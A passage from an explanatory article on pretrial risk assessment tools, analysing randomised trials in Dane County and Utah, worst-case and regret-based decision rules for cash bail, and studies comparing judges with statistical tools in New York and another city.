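This is exact apart from sampling error, and it is negative if s is above the break-even chance, ℓ/(1 + ℓ). At ℓ = 1, following the tool helps if more than half of the people the judge chose to release were arrested again.

Suppose the tool recommends release for everyone in a group, but the judge orders cash bail for a share b of them. Following the tool would release that share too, and nobody knows how many of them would then have a new arrest. In the worst case all of them would, so U = b. This is above zero at every cost ratio, so no recommendation of release can pass with data from one arm alone.

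The second arm of the trial narrows the range a little, as before. If g is the increase in correct releases in this group when the judge sees the printout, the worst case becomes

U = b − (1 + ℓ) × g.

In Dane County, b was 14.9 per 100 defendants recommended for release, and the commissioner released 3.5 more per 100 when he had the printout. Even if all those extra releases went well, U would fall below zero only if ℓ exceeded about 3.3. At ℓ = 1, the worst case is about 8 extra mistakes per 100 of these defendants.

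Ben-Michael and colleagues call the criterion conservative because it requires strong evidence before anyone overrides the judge. But in practice, it can justify adding cash bail orders much more easily than removing them.

The effect would be stronger at a low cost ratio. Suppose that 30% of the people whom the commissioner released against a recommendation of cash bail had a new arrest, which is within the range estimated earlier. At ℓ = 0.25, the break-even chance is 20%, so requiring him to follow every recommendation of cash bail, but none of release, would cut the loss by about 2.6 per 100 cases. It would also raise the share of defendants given cash bail from 25% to 46%. Following the full table would raise that share only to 36%, because the table also recommends release for some people whom the commissioner held.

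### The rules learned from Dane County

For new arrests, with both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the learned rule is to follow the tool only when the FTA and NCA scores are relatively high and the violence flag is on. Following the tool in these cases always means ordering cash bail, because Dane County's table recommends it for everyone with the flag.

The flag was on in 303 of the 1,891 cases, or 16%. They were spread over 18 combinations of the other two scores, with 1 to 68 cases in each. Just under 60 of the flagged defendants scored 5 or 6 on both scales.

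Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that this rule would lower the error rate by 0.004 in the worst case, or about 7 fewer mistakes in the whole data set, and they stress that the improvement is small. The comparison is with the judge alone, so the estimate for these defendants uses only the cases decided without the printout. Before any adjustment for records, a gain of this size means that among the people the judge released in these groups, about three more had a new arrest than did not. If two of those with a new arrest had not been arrested, the gain would have disappeared.

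A companion rule decides when to show the judge the recommendation. It doesn't require a worst-case analysis, because the difference in loss between showing and not showing the recommendation can be identified exactly. For new arrests, the best increasing rule is again to show it only when both scores are relatively high and the flag is on. The estimated gain is 0.01, or one fewer mistake per 100 cases.

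The preprint's appendix gives the results for all three outcomes. The table shows them as changes in mistakes per 100 cases, compared with never showing the recommendation or never requiring the judge to follow it.

| Outcome | Show: increasing rule | Show: decreasing rule | Follow: increasing rule | Follow: decreasing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date (FTA) | −0.12 | −3.18 | 0 | −0.14 |
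| New arrest or citation (NCA) | −1.01 | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0 |
| New violent arrest or citation (NVCA) | −0.08 | −2.25 | −0.02 | 0 |

The results for following the recommendation are much as the formulas predict. A decreasing rule has to start with low scores, where the tool mostly recommends release, so the possible gain is almost zero. An increasing rule can start with the highest scores, where the tool recommends cash bail, but even there the gains are close to zero.

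The results for showing the recommendation are harder to interpret. For new arrests, a rule that shows it at low scores does almost as well as one that shows it at high scores, but for missed court dates and violent arrests, showing it at low scores does far better. A court cannot show the recommendation for one outcome and hide it for another, so these results do not give it usable advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that a court should not provide the PSA in the vast majority of cases, but they base that conclusion only on new arrests and on rules that show the recommendation at high scores.

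Much of the table may be noise. It has no standard errors, and the estimate for the whole sample had a margin of error of about seven mistakes per 100 cases. The same cases were also used to choose each rule and to measure its gain. Never showing the recommendation, or never following it, is always an option with a value of exactly 0, so the chosen rule can't appear harmful, and even random data would usually produce a small gain. A fair test would apply these rules to the roughly 60% of trial cases that are not in the interim data.

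### Other ways to decide without the missing outcomes

The worst case is only one way to handle outcomes that nobody saw. Take three invented groups of 100 defendants each, with ℓ = 1:

- High scores: the tool recommends cash bail. The judge releases 40 people, and 26 of them have a new arrest. Following the tool would remove 26 mistakes and add 14, a change of −12.
- Middle scores: the tool recommends cash bail. The judge releases 60, and 24 have a new arrest. Following the tool would change the number of mistakes by +12.
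- Low scores: the tool recommends release. The judge orders cash bail for 20, and the second arm shows that at least 5 of them would have caused no trouble. Between 0 and 15 of the 20 would have had a new arrest, so the change is between −20 and +10.

The judge should follow the tool's recommendation at high scores but not at middle scores. This holds under every criterion, because every relevant outcome at those scores is known. At low scores, the answer depends on the criterion.

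Under the worst-case criterion, the county leaves the judge free, because requiring her to follow the tool could add 10 mistakes and leaving her free adds none. Under minimax regret, the county works out how much worse each choice could turn out than the other, and picks the one with the smaller figure. Requiring her to follow the tool could turn out 10 mistakes worse, and leaving her free could turn out 20 worse, so the county requires her to follow it. A county that considered only the best case would also require this, as would one that relied on a best guess. For instance, if it guessed that a quarter of the 20 would have had a new arrest, it would expect the requirement to add 5 mistakes and remove 15, a net change of −10.

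The choice of criterion also determines how much weight needless bail must have before the county binds the judge to release people with low scores:

| Criterion | Bind the judge to release if ℓ is above |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 3 |
| Minimax regret | 0.6 |
| Best guess (a quarter would have a new arrest) | 0.33 |
| Best case | 0 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues mention minimax regret as an alternative but leave it to future work. Nobody seems to have published the rule it would select in Dane County.

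The worst-case criterion is defensible because the law gives the decision to a judge, and a county that takes it away should be able to show that doing so does not make outcomes worse. The criterion also protects against the possibility that the judge had good reasons for holding someone the tool rated as safe.

However, the more often a judge orders cash bail when the recommendation is release, the larger b becomes and the harder it is to overrule her. Utah's judges did this in 53% of cases without the tool.

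The result also depends on treating the judge's decisions as the default. Suppose the county instead released everyone by default and ordered cash bail only if that would reduce the loss even in the worst case. In the high-scoring group, cash bail for all 100 people would prevent at least 26 false negatives but might produce as many as 74 false positives, so it would fail the test. The judge's own 60 bail orders in that group would also fail, because perhaps none of those people would have had a new arrest if released. American law treats release as the norm before trial, so this default is at least as easy to defend as the judge's present decisions. When this many outcomes are missing, alternatives to the default will usually fail the test, whichever default the county chooses.

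### Changing the tool instead of binding the judge

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the judge free to follow or reject the recommendation, and look for better scoring rules and cut-offs. They again choose the option with the best worst case, but the default is now the existing tool. Because that tool is among the candidates and its performance is known, the chosen version can't be worse if the assumptions hold. With limited data, this guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and up to sampling error.

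The trial randomised whether the judge saw the printout, but fixed rules determined what was on it. The tool flagged everyone with four or more violence points and nobody with fewer, so the data do not directly show how someone with five points would fare without the flag. Researchers have to extrapolate from people with fewer points.

In an invented example, a tool flags only defendants who have both a pending charge and a prior conviction. Among unflagged defendants, the rate of new violent arrests is 3% for those with neither, 5% for those with only a pending charge and 6% for those with only a conviction. If each fact adds a fixed amount to the risk (2 percentage points for the charge and 3 for the conviction), people with both would have a rate of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8% without the flag. If their actual rate with the flag is higher, at 9%, the county can drop the flag. But nobody with only one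 of the two facts was flagged, so the county can't use these data to justify extending the flag to them.

For the real violence flag, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the two arms of the trial at each points total. They assumed a limit on how much the effect of showing the printout changes from one total to the next. They set this limit at three times the largest jump in their estimates, which gave 0.047 per point for printouts without the flag and 1.3 for printouts with it. The limit of 1.3 rules out almost nothing, because an effect on a probability must lie between −1 and 1. It comes from an estimated jump of about 0.43 between five and six points, and only about 15 defendants had six points.

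They then counted every flag, correct or not, as a harm of 1, and each new violent arrest as a greater harm. If a violent arrest counts as less than 11 times as harmful as a flag, the safe choice is to raise the threshold from four points to six, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, the safe choice is to keep the present threshold. These results use an 80% confidence level, which is lower than usual, though Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the pattern holds under other choices.

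Whether a violent arrest is 11 times as bad as a flag depends on what the flag does to the defendant. Using Baughman's low estimate of the cost of an assault, the arrest is 11 times as bad if a flag adds about 4 days in jail on average. Using the high estimate, the flag would have to add about 43 days. An average of 4 days is plausible for a flag that automatically triggers a recommendation of cash bail, but 43 seems too high, since the commissioner sometimes disregarded that recommendation and some defendants pay the bail.

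The results of changing the points for each fact, while keeping the threshold at four, also depend heavily on the assumptions. If each fact has a separate, fixed effect, enough data would determine what each version of the flag does. If pairs of facts can also interact, the remaining uncertainty is more than 75% of its maximum, even before sampling error. Under that weaker assumption, the data can show the effect both with and without a flag for only 28 cases, all involving people over 21 with a violent charge, a pending case and a prior conviction.

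The researchers found no change to the table that turns the FTA and NCA scores into a recommendation that was safe enough to make. A new table would affect defendants through the judge's decisions, so the researchers would have to extrapolate both how she would respond to different recommendations and how defendants would then behave. The data were too noisy for that. Keeping the existing table is little evidence that it is good, because a cautious method keeps the present rule whenever the evidence is weak. In a simulated example where the best rule was known, the rule chosen by the cautious method improved results by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best rule.

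The two analyses are hard to combine into one policy. The learned follow rule would require the judge to order cash bail for some defendants with the violence flag, but the revised threshold would remove the flag from nearly all flagged defendants. The analyses use different outcomes and weigh harms differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a county that considers a violent arrest less than 11 times as bad as a flag would have good reason to revise the flag's threshold before requiring judges to follow it.

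## Does the answer change when the effects of bail itself are counted?

The answer can change. A risk score estimates what a defendant would do if released without cash bail, but cash bail prevents trouble only if it changes what the defendant does. In Utah, judges ordered cash bail far more often than the tool recommended it. Showing them the recommendation led to more releases, which was probably an improvement unless one considers the burden of cash bail very small. Requiring judges to follow the recommendation might have helped much more, but that depends on how the people they did not release would have behaved if released.

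### Four types of defendant

Let Y(1) be what a defendant would do under cash bail, just as Y(0) is what the same person would do if released without it, with 1 meaning a new arrest. Together they give four types, which Imai and colleagues call safe, preventable, backlash and hopeless:

| Type | If released | Under cash bail | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest | Release |
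| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest | Cash bail, if it costs less than the arrest |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest | Release |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest | Release |

Preventable and hopeless defendants both have a risk of 100% if released, but cash bail helps only with the preventable ones. A risk score rates backlash defendants as perfectly safe. Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores* gives the example of a backlash defendant who loses a job while waiting to post bail.

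Cash bail may be better at preventing missed court dates than new crime. Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs* points out that under state law a defendant does not forfeit a commercial bail bond because of an arrest for a new crime, and concludes that money bonds do not deter such crimes. If cash bail prevents new arrests in Utah, it probably does so mainly by detaining people who can't pay.

If three hypothetical groups of 100 defendants each included 30 people who would be arrested again if released, the groups would get the same risk score.

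| Group | Safe | Preventable | Backlash | Hopeless | Arrests if all released | Arrests if all given bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 24 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 40 |

The loss formula used so far also treats the three groups alike. At ℓ = 0.25, the loss in each group is 30 if everyone is released and 17.5 if everyone is given cash bail, so the formula favours cash bail in all three. Suppose instead that each arrest adds 1 to the loss, whether the person was released or given cash bail, and that each bail order adds 0.2. The loss from giving everyone cash bail is then 26 in group A (6 from arrests and 20 from bail orders), 50 in group B and 60 in group C. The loss from releasing everyone is still 30, so cash bail is the better choice only in group A.

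Nobody can observe the same person under both orders, so nobody can ever tell anyone's type from court records. Even a perfect randomised experiment would only show how many people have a new arrest under each order. The gap between the two numbers equals the number of backlash defendants minus the number of preventable ones. The gap is 10 in group C, but it would also be 10 in a group with 10 backlash defendants and no preventable ones.

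### Adding regret to the costs

Imai and colleagues propose replacing risk scores with triage scores, which would estimate how likely a defendant is to be of each type. They have not built one. They set out how to value decisions when both potential outcomes count, and apply the method to the Utah trial.

They set the cost of an arrest after release at 1 and add three other numbers:

- c is the cost of a cash bail order.
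- k is the cost of an arrest after cash bail, from 0 to 1.
- r is the regret about ordering cash bail for someone who would have had no arrest if released.

To limit the number of choices, they set the opposite regret, about releasing someone who would have had no arrest under cash bail, at r × k. The total costs are:

| Type | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | r × k | c + r |
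| Preventable | 1 + r × k | c |
| Backlash | 0 | c + k + r |
| Hopeless | 1 | c + k |

Each total loss is the sum of two parts, one that depends on what happens under the chosen order and one that depends on what would have happened under the alternative. Neither part depends on both outcomes together. This restriction, called additivity, makes it possible to calculate the average loss from data that never contain both outcomes for one person. Oddly, it also assigns a loss of r × k to releasing a safe defendant, even though nothing went wrong.

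The table leads to a new break-even rule. If p₀ is the chance of a new arrest after release and p₁ the chance under cash bail, then cash bail has the lower expected cost when

p₀ − k × p₁ > (c + r × (1 − k)) / (1 + r).

If k is 0, arrests after cash bail don't count as a loss, so p₁ drops out and the rule reduces to the earlier one with ℓ = (c + r)/(1 − c). A risk score is enough to apply that version. If k is 1, the rule becomes p₀ − p₁ > c/(1 + r), so cash bail has to reduce the chance of an arrest by more than the threshold on the right-hand side.

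Regret can therefore raise or lower the penalty on bail. With c = 0.2, going from no regret to r = 1 raises the penalty from 0.2 to 0.6 if k is 0, but lowers it to 0.1 if k is 1. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that when there are only two possible orders, ordinary penalties without regret can represent the same preferences. Regret matters more when judges have three or more options.

### The trial in Utah

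Utah's courts introduced the PSA on 29 May 2018, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah courts quietly rolled out a new way to set a suspect's* (2018). About seven months earlier, a legislative committee had passed a motion encouraging the courts to halt the change. Bail bond companies also objected because they expected that fewer people would have to pay for release.

Utah Courts announced a Harvard study in five counties, but the June 2026 preprint by Imai and colleagues covers four: Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan. The trial was randomised by defendant, but the analysis uses only each person's first arrest, which leaves 9,855 cases. Some arrested people never entered the trial because the state's software could not read their out-of-state records. Imai and colleagues describe the number of people excluded this way as unknown but not huge.

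The judge decided from the online file, without a hearing, and ruled at the same time on whether the police had probable cause for the arrest. The file held the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two. The judge could also search online for a criminal record. A later hearing could change the judge's order. The follow-up lasted two years, and a new arrest or citation counted only if the offence could lead to jail.

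The next table groups low bail, high bail and remand as "cash bail", and counts every recommendation other than release on own recognizance as a recommendation against release. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Judge alone | Judge with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, tool recommended release | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Judge released, tool recommended against it | 5.0% | 5.6% |
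| Judge ordered cash bail, tool recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge ordered cash bail, tool recommended against release | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Judge's order matched the recommendation | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Without the printout, judges ordered cash bail for 80% of the people whom the tool recommended releasing and 85% of everyone else, so their orders were only weakly related to the recommendation. Earlier practice may explain this. According to Utah Courts, judges had received no information about criminal history at this stage, and many relied on a schedule with a standard bail amount for each charge.

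With the printout, the first figure fell to 72% and the second barely changed, to 84%. In Dane County, the printout shifted the commissioner's decisions in both directions. The tools were about equally severe, recommending against release in 35% of cases in Utah and 36% in Dane County. But without the printout, judges in Utah ordered cash bail more than three times as often as those in Dane County.

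### Judges released more people when they saw the tool

For two possible orders, the comparison between judge alone and judge with tool needs only the trial's randomisation and the other conditions described earlier. Imai and colleagues prove that this remains true when the effects of bail count. We can therefore apply the earlier subtraction to their published percentages for new arrests. These are the changes per 100 cases when judges had the printout, before any adjustment for defendants' records:

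| | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Releases without cash bail | +5.3 | +3.7 to +6.9 |
| False negatives | +0.8 | +0.2 to +1.5 |
| False positives | −4.5 | −6.0 to −2.9 |
| All mistakes (ℓ = 1) | −3.6 | −5.3 to −1.9 |
| New arrests after either order | +0.8 | −0.7 to +2.3 |

Unlike in Dane County, the reduction in mistakes is too large to be a likely result of chance. The tool helps if ℓ is above about 0.19, and the advantage is statistically clear from about 0.4. The tool recommended release for 64.1% of defendants in the arm with the printout and 66.0% in the other, so defendants whose judges saw the printout may have been a little riskier to begin with. That would make the tool look slightly worse than it was.

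Counting arrests after cash bail hardly changes this estimate. Such arrests made up 14.1% of all cases in both arms, so it makes almost no difference how much they cost. The judge with the tool does better whenever the price of bail is above about 0.16. The next table turns that limit back into c, the cost of a bail order:

| Regret r | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c above 0.16 | c above 0.16 | c above 0.16 |
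| 0.1 | c above 0.07 | c above 0.12 | c above 0.17 |
| 0.5 | Any c | Any c | c above 0.23 |
| 1 | Any c | Any c | c above 0.31 |

If regret is left out of the calculation, showing the judge the printout was worthwhile if one arrest is less than about six times as bad as one order of cash bail. If an arrest is worse than that, the judge did better without the printout.

Sampling error matters more when arrests after bail are counted. Without regret, the tool's advantage is statistically clear once c reaches about 0.28 if k is 0, but only once c reaches about 0.48 if k is 1. The judge alone is clearly better only if both k and c are close to 0. Imai and colleagues noted the same loss of certainty in preliminary results they presented in January 2026.

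The preprint reports its adjusted results as shaded maps for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. In all of them, a higher cost of bail favours the judge with the tool. Some regret also favours the tool, but the effect weakens as regret grows, because regret about not having ordered bail grows too. Both patterns fit the table. Imai and colleagues add that the region favouring the tool generally expands as k rises. The published counts for new arrests would not lead us to expect this, because with any regret the required c rises with k. Their adjustment for defendants' records and the affidavits may explain the difference.

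There was no hearing, so defendants could not have heard the judge mention the printout, but it might have affected them later in the case. Utah Courts planned to make each PSA report public once prosecutors filed charges, so that lawyers could use it in later arguments about release. If the courts did this only for defendants in the printout arm, the tool could have influenced those defendants' later hearings as well as the first order. This problem would not arise if the courts treated both arms alike. Neither the courts' FAQ nor the preprint explains which they did during the randomised trial.

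### Why a binding rule is harder to assess

Requiring judges to follow the tool would have reversed the order in 57.7% of the cases decided without the printout. Almost all of these reversals would have released someone the judge had given cash bail, so nobody knows what that person would have done if released. In Dane County, most reversals would have imposed cash bail on someone the judge had released.

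With data only from the arm without the printout, the Dane County method would give a range about 105 mistakes per 100 cases wide at ℓ = 1, twice the 52.7% of cases in the hidden group. Adding the second arm narrows the range to about 96. The tool alone might have made anywhere from 48 fewer mistakes per 100 cases than the judge alone to 48 more. In other words, between 2% and 93% of the hidden group could have been arrested again if released.

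Imai and colleagues therefore rely on the earlier assumption that the judges' files contain everything that influenced both the order and the outcome. Among people with the same recorded facts, affidavit, recommendation and trial arm, they can then use the outcomes of those released to estimate how those given cash bail would have fared if released, and vice versa.

The affidavits were the difficult part, because they are free text. The researchers converted them into usable data in three steps:

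1. They prompted an openly available language model to reproduce each affidavit word for word, and recorded the numbers inside the model as it did so.
2. They trained a neural network to condense these numbers into a short list of features that help to predict both the judge's order and a new arrest.
3. They added these features to the defendant's age, race, gender, charges, criminal record and PSA scores when they estimated what would happen under each order.

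The language model was used only to represent the text, not to rate defendants or recommend orders. Using the full text directly would have made nearly every case unique and the judge's order almost perfectly predictable, leaving no similar defendants to compare.

For each defendant, the final estimate starts from the predicted outcome under an order. If the defendant actually received that order, the researchers correct the prediction by adding its error divided by the estimated chance of receiving the order. Suppose a defendant had a 10% chance of release and a predicted 20% chance of a new arrest if released, and was released and not arrested. The correction is −0.2/0.1, or −2, because this person represents ten similar defendants, nine of whom got cash bail. Rare releases can therefore have a large influence on the estimate. If judges never released some kinds of defendant, the method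 fails for those kinds, even if the researchers saw every file, because the data contain no released defendants like them.

### What the learned rule does to bail rates

Under this assumption, Imai and colleagues can search for a rule that performs better than the judges. They use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the defendant that leads to an order. Their tree asks at most two questions per defendant, and each path through it must cover at least 10 cases.

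The tree recommends less cash bail than the judges ordered at some cost settings and more at others. For missed court dates with mild regret (r = 0.1), raising k makes it recommend substantially less cash bail at the same cost per order. This is because, under the break-even rule, everyone who would miss court if released counts in favour of cash bail when k is 0. As k rises, hopeless defendants stop counting in its favour, and backlash defendants count more heavily against it.

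The results presented in January supported the same conclusion, using a simpler set of rules that varied only the threshold for the violence flag. Depending on the losses assumed, the best threshold changed the share of cash bail by between −6% and +31%. Counting both potential outcomes led to more lenient choices.

As regret and the cost of bail rise, the tree's estimated results worsen much less than those of judges with or without the tool. This is unsurprising, because the tree can adapt to these costs, while the judges ordered cash bail in about four-fifths of cases regardless of them. The preprint describes no separate sample for testing the tree, so the tree's estimated advantage may be partly luck. Race and gender were among the facts available for choosing the tree's questions, and a court would have to rule them out before considering such a tree.

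The appendix derives a formula for the tool alone, but the discussion of results compares only judges with and without the tool, and judges with the tree. The published percentages still allow a rough check. In the arm without the printout, 9.8% of the people whom judges released in line with a recommendation were arrested again. If the hidden group had the same rate, the tool alone would have made about 39 fewer mistakes per 100 cases than the judge at ℓ = 1.

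### If the judges knew more than the researchers

The assumption could fail even with the judges' files in hand. The preprint does not list the county or the judge among the facts in its analysis. If one county has harsher judges and more active police, its defendants would get more cash bail and have more new arrests, and cash bail would seem to cause the arrests. The affidavits may reveal the county, but the short list of features might not capture it. A judge who looked up a record online may also have seen details that the PSA's nine factors leave out.

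If the assumption is false, the comparison between judge alone and judge with tool still holds, but the estimates for the tree and for the tool alone do not. A one-way rule that requires release whenever the tool recommends it can be used to test how much hidden knowledge would have to matter. Compared with the judge alone, this rule changes only the orders for the hidden group, 14.0% of whom had a new arrest after being given cash bail. The table shows how the verdict on the rule depends on what this group would have done if released.

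| Would have a new arrest if released | Change in mistakes per 100 cases (ℓ = 1) | Rule is better if the price of bail is above (k = 0) | Rule is better if the price of bail is above (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −42 | 0.10 | Any price |
| 20% | −32 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 30% | −21 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The last two columns show how counting arrests after bail changes the answer. Setting k to 0 assumes that cash bail prevents every arrest that would have followed release. But about one in seven of these people had a new arrest despite cash bail. Setting k to 1 counts those arrests, which strengthens the case for release.

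At ℓ = 1, the one-way rule does worse than the judges only if more than half of the hidden group would have had a new arrest, about five times the rate among those released with the same recommendation. It is hard to believe that the judges picked out such a group, since they decided from a short file and ordered cash bail almost as often for people with good records as for people with bad ones. Hidden knowledge could matter much more if bail itself is given a low weight. If 30% of the group would have had a new arrest, the rule does worse at any weight below 0.30 when arrests after bail are ignored, or below 0.16 when they count in full.

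This is stronger support for using less cash bail in Utah than for using this particular tool. Across both arms, about 11% of people released in line with a recommendation had a new arrest, compared with about 17% of those released against one. If those rates held for everyone, and ignoring the effects of bail, following the tool would be better than both releasing everyone and setting cash bail for everyone only if ℓ were between about 0.12 and 0.20. Releasing everyone would be better above that range, and cash bail for everyone would be better below it.

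Combining three orders as "cash bail" also hides some of what judges did. A judge who saw the printout and changed remand to $200 bail made a large difference to the defendant, but this analysis records no change. Keeping the four orders separate would show the change, but the two arms would then generally not be enough to compare a judge with and without the tool, because a case that leaves one order could move to any of the other three. The comparison would usually also require assuming that the researchers saw all the information the judge saw.

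## What do studies that use the random assignment of cases to judges find?

These studies find that most judges are worse than a statistical tool at telling risky defendants from safe ones. In one large city, about 90% of the judges released people who got into more trouble than the same number of people chosen by the tool would have. The studies give less support to replacing judges in every case, and they have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They also don't measure the same thing as the Dane County trial, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results and the trial's.

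### One lenient judge and one strict judge

In many courts, which judge hears a case depends on who is on duty when the police bring the defendant in. Some judges release far more people than others, so whether some defendants go home depends on which judge they happen to get. Lenient judges therefore release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and their records show how those people behave.

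The studies compare defendants who were released with defendants who were jailed. A defendant who pays bail counts as released, and one who can't pay counts as jailed, so the studies don't compare cash bail with release without it.

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge are each randomly assigned 1,000 cases. The strict judge releases 700 people, so a fair test of the tool is to estimate what would happen if the court released the 700 people with the lowest risk scores.

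| Per 1,000 cases | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Released and missed court | 98 | 135 |
| **Of the 700 people with the lowest scores:** | | |
| Released | 520 | 660 |
| Released and missed court | 47 | 70 |
| Jailed, so outcome unknown | 180 | 40 |

The strict judge's records alone show that between 47 and 227 of the 700 low scorers would miss court. The lenient judge's records narrow this range to between 70 and 110, which applies to both groups because the cases were assigned at random. The strict judge's decisions led to 98 missed court dates, so the tool would do better than she did unless more than 28 of the 40 people whose outcomes are unknown would have missed court.

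Extrapolation turns the range into a single estimate. The strict judge released 74% of the low scorers, and 9.0% of those she released missed court. The lenient judge released 94%, of whom 10.6% missed court. Extending a straight line through these two points gives a rate of about 11% if all 700 low scorers were released, or 77 people missing court. On this estimate, following the tool would prevent 21 of the strict judge's 98 missed court dates without jailing more people than she did.

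Another method needs no extrapolation, because it uses only the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, and the court knows which of them missed court. It calculates what would have happened if the 200 with the highest scores had been jailed instead. If 60 of those 200 missed court, 75 missed court dates remain among the other 700 people, which is again fewer than the strict judge's 98. But this tests a combination of judge and tool, because the lenient judge picked the first 100 people to jail and the tool picked only the next 200.

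Both methods assume that cases are assigned to judges at random and that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or jailing people. If the lenient judge also orders drug treatment that keeps people out of trouble, her records will make release look safer than it would be under another judge.

The straight line requires something more. It treats the difference between the two judges as the result of how many people they release, when it might reflect how well they choose. If the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting people who will miss court, those she releases are safer than average. The line then ends too low, which flatters the tool. With dozens of judges, such differences may cancel out, but not if lenient judges tend to be the more skilled ones. (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull rely on random assignment in a similar way to measure racial disparities in New York City.)

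### A trained model in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares New York City's judges with a model trained on the city's cases from 2008 to 2013. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses only facts that judges had at the hearing, and it predicts missed court dates, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges released about 74% of the roughly 758,000 defendants in the data, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

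The researchers then simulated a policy of releasing people in order of predicted risk, starting with the safest:

- If the city jailed as many people as before, missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7%. Per 100 defendants, that is a fall from about 11 to about 8.
- If the city accepted as many missed court dates as before, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. Per 100 defendants, that is a fall from about 26 to about 15.

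The abstract calls the first result a reduction in "crime", but in the main analysis "crime" means missed court dates. The simulated policy also reduced arrests for every category of crime, including violent crime.

To produce these figures, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated outcomes for jailed people from those of released people with similar records. This would overstate the gain if judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records leave out. To check for this, the researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency and started from the people whom the most lenient group released, as in the second method above. Stricter judges jailed more people, and their defendants missed fewer court dates. Choosing the additional people to jail by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while jailing fewer than half as many of them.

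The mistakes were most obvious at the top of the risk scale. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

Part of the gain may come from consistency rather than better prediction. Two judges might both rank defendants perfectly by risk, but one might release anyone with a risk below 40% and the other only those below 15%. Across their combined cases, some people with a risk of 35% would go free while others with a risk of 20% stayed in jail. Applying a single cut-off would improve the overall results even if the ranking of defendants stayed the same.

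### Mistakes that no cost ratio can excuse

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, raises a similar objection. Comparing a model with all judges together does not show that the judges predict badly unless they all weigh the harm of jail against the harm of pretrial misconduct in the same way, use the same weighting for every kind of defendant, and have equally good private information. He therefore tests New York's judges one at a time, without assuming how much weight each gives to jail or what each learned in the courtroom.

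The test uses the break-even rule, under which a judge should jail someone whose chance of missing court is above her break-even chance. That threshold depends on how she weighs jailing someone against a missed court date. Suppose 40% of the people she releases from one group miss court. Her break-even chance must be at least 40%. Suppose she also jails people from another group of the same race, and other judges' results show at most 25% of them would have missed court. Her break-even chance must then be at most 25%. Both can't be true, so she has misjudged at least one of the groups, whatever her values or what she heard in court.

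The test has to specify which of the defendant's characteristics may affect how the judge weighs the two mistakes. If she may value liberty differently for every kind of defendant, some set of values can explain any pattern of decisions. Rambachan tries several versions. In one, the defendant's race may affect this weighing, but a history of missed court dates may affect only her estimate of the risk.

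Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the same figure from the version he published in 2024. The figure is a minimum because a judge passes the test if some combination of permitted values and private information could explain her decisions, so she can pass without predicting well.

The judges who failed tended to underreact to differences in risk. They treated the safest and the riskiest defendants too much alike. Rambachan therefore simulated two ways of replacing their decisions with an algorithm's, and scored each by a weighted average of the detention rate and the share of released people who missed court:

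| What the algorithm decides | Result under worst-case assumptions about jailed people |
|---|---|
| Only the cases with very low or very high predicted risk, where the mistakes occur | At least as good as the judges, and up to 20% better |
| All of these judges' cases | Better or worse depending on the weights, and up to 25% worse |

One plausible reason is that judges' private information helps in the middle of the scale, where records are less informative, but not at the extremes. This favours a partial binding rule over a full one. Such a rule could also require release at very low risk, although this requirement almost never passed the worst-case test in Dane County. Requiring release is easier to justify in New York, because other judges had released many people like those a strict judge jailed.

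### Sixty-two judges who could override the tool

The New York studies compare judges with models that the judges never saw. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could see a tool's recommendation and override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

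The city's tool was a points table developed and tested on local defendants. Like the PSA, it gave FTA and NCA scores from 1 to 6. It recommended detention only for people with an NCA score of 6, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Overall, they released 83% of defendants.

For each judge, the researchers found the score cut-off that would release the same share of people as she did. They estimated the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among people scoring below that cut-off by drawing a line through the results of all 62 judges, as in the earlier example. They then compared it with the rate among the people she released. A judge who overrides the tool only because she prefers to release more people will match the tool's misconduct rate. She will do better or worse than the tool only if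 she ranks defendants differently.

On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. After allowing for sampling error in each judge's results, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6.1 points) and 69% did worse than releasing people at random (standard error 14.1 points). The abstract of the journal version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, repeats the 90% figure.

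The result does not depend much on which kinds of misconduct the researchers count. When they weighted each kind by its estimated social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

### How much depends on the extrapolation?

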